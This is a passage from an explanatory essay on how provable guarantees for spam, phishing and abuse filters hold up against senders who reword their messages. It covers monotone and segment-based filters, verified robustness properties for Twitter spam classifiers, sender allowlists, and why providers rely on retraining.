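The network filled up short files with a special padding value, which it had learned to score as slightly suspicious. Adding data to a file displaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. The reasoning about added features was correct, but adding data also removed features. An email filter would have a similar flaw if it read only the first part of a message or divided the score by the message's length.

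Even a perfectly monotone filter doesn't protect against senders removing or replacing words. "Cheap m0rtgage" still scores 1.0 and gets through unless the filter also normalises the text. Fleshman and colleagues deliberately left out newly written spam, and argued that forcing spammers to rewrite their messages was valuable because it would take them more effort. That argument was stronger in 2018 than it is today, because a language model can now do the rewriting for almost nothing.

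### Guarantees from scoring segments

A filter can keep its negative weights and still resist some additions if it scores a message in segments and blocks it when any segment is above the threshold. Adding another segment can't help the sender, because the segment that caused the block is still there. Innocent words still lower the score of the segment they are in, so the bank's letter gets through if "mortgage" and "thanks" are in the same segment.

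The proof holds only if the old segments stay intact. With segments of two words, the invented filter blocks "cheap mortgage agenda thanks". If the sender instead writes "cheap agenda mortgage thanks", the two segments score 0.0 and 0.5, and the message gets through. Jorgensen and colleagues defeated their two-halves filter the same way, by mixing good words into the text.

Long legitimate messages are also more likely to be blocked, because the filter can make a mistake on each segment. If it wrongly flags one legitimate segment in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, it blocks 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, of legitimate messages with 20 segments. To block only one of these messages in 1,000, it would need to flag only about one legitimate segment in 20,000, which requires a higher threshold and lets more spam through.

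A provider can combine normalisation, a monotone filter and segments, but "low-cost home loan" still scores zero in all of them.

### Properties that hold for every input

Researchers usually report the share of test messages that have a certificate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, object that attackers don't have to choose messages like those in the test and may find one that has no certificate. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted properties that hold for every possible input, such as monotonicity.

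They applied this to Twitter accounts that posted spam, using 15 facts about each account, such as its age and its number of followers. Their classifier had to satisfy five properties:

- Certain features can move the score in only one direction. Following more people can't make an account look less suspicious, for example.
- Changing one feature that is cheap to change, such as the length of the profile description, can move the score only by a limited amount.
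- If the classifier is at least 98% sure that an account is a spammer, changing any one cheap feature can't reverse the decision.
- To reverse such a decision through cheap features, the attacker has to change features from more than one group, such as the number of tweets and the share with links.
- A small change to all the features at once can move the score only slightly.

The training program looks for a pair of inputs that violates a property, adjusts the classifier to remove the violation, and looks again. It finishes only when a solver has shown that no violation exists. Classifiers trained on simulated attacks, without this final check, usually violated the properties they had been trained to satisfy.

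| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | Legitimate accounts flagged | Proved properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no constraints | 87.0% | 2.3% | None |
| Decision trees, monotone | 86.7% | 2.7% | One-directional features |
| Weighted sum, monotone | 70.1% | 2.4% | One-directional features, small changes |
| Classifier of Chen and colleagues | 81.6% | 2.4% | All five |

Monotonicity lowered the decision trees' detection rate very little, so the large losses that Fleshman and colleagues found are not inevitable. Decision trees can represent combinations of features that a weighted sum can't. Chen and colleagues also required monotonicity for only six of the 15 features, while Fleshman and colleagues required it for every word. Guaranteeing all five properties lowered detection more, by 5.4 percentage points, and training the Twitter account classifiers took a median of 29 hours instead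 of about a minute.

Some of the guarantees deliberately let the attacker evade the filter by spending money. For example, more followers can make an account look less suspicious, but in 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum, accounts with more followers sold for higher prices. The guarantee is that spammers must pay to exploit this feature. The method is harder to apply to the wording of an email, where nearly every feature is cheap to change.

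These properties limit how the classifier's answers can change, but don't require the answers to be right. A filter that never blocks anything satisfies all five. The value of the properties therefore depends on how much spam the filter catches, which still has to be measured on real data.

### Accepting only known senders

A provider can get a complete guarantee against rewording by ignoring the text and delivering only authenticated messages from the recipient's contacts. Since the decision doesn't depend on the words, no choice of words can get a stranger's message through. The guarantee holds as long as attackers can't forge the authentication. It doesn't cover a hijacked account or a contact who starts sending spam.

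This filter blocks all mail from strangers, which is a much larger set than spam. Job applicants, new customers and old friends with new addresses could no longer reach the recipient. A website's message confirming a new account wouldn't arrive either, unless the recipient had added the sender beforehand. The estate agents in Proofpoint's example need to hear from strangers to do business, so they couldn't use such a filter even though it would have stopped the attack.

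Accepting messages only from known senders makes more sense for a child's mailbox or for private messages on a social platform, where many people don't want to hear from strangers. Elsewhere, a provider can let known senders through and send everyone else's mail to an ordinary filter. This reduces false positives among known senders, but it no longer guarantees that a stranger can't get through by choosing the right words.

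### Why providers rely on retraining and costs

Providers don't rely on proofs because nobody can specify the unwanted messages exactly, and every larger set that somebody can specify contains too much mail that people want. For example, a provider could accept only known senders without defining spam, but this would block legitimate mail from everyone else.

Even a much better classifier would make some errors, because the same advertisement may be welcome to one recipient and spam to another. An attacker who can resend a successful message can turn a small error rate into a large one. A fixed filter therefore isn't enough, though this doesn't explain why retraining works as well as it does.

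Retraining works because the provider can update the filter after spam gets through, and because little harm is done in the meantime. If a thousand people see a pill advertisement before the filter learns to block it, they lose a few seconds each, and the spammer may not have earned enough to pay for the next attempt. Retraining would be much less reassuring if a single missed message could do serious damage.

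These explanations don't apply equally to phishing and abuse:

| Explanation | Bulk spam | Phishing | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify the unwanted messages exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some errors are unavoidable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking legitimate messages is costly | Yes | Yes, but missing an attack may cost more | Yes |
| The provider can respond before much harm is done | Usually | Often not | Sometimes |
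| One missed message does little harm | Yes | No | It depends on the message |

Phishing is no easier to define than spam, since real banks and employers also ask people to sign in or pay. But one successful attack may cost a company more than $100,000, and a small campaign may be over in minutes. If missing a phishing email is 100 times as bad as blocking a legitimate message, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being phishing. Just above that threshold, it would block about 99 legitimate messages for each attack it stopped. Few companies would accept that for all their mail, so a better threshold can't solve the problem alone.

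An abusive post does harm through its meaning, and people often disagree about what a post means. A platform can remove a post after someone reports it, but the victim has usually read it by then. Even one post may do a great deal of harm if it contains a threat or exposes a home address, though a single insult may do little. Making abuse unprofitable doesn't help much, since most abusers earn nothing from it.

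Where one missed message can be so costly, it may be easier to prove something about what happens after delivery. If a company's payment system blocks payments to new accounts until the phone check is done, an email alone can't cause such a payment, whatever it contains and whoever appears to have sent it. The guarantee holds only if employees actually make the call and the supplier's phone line is secure.
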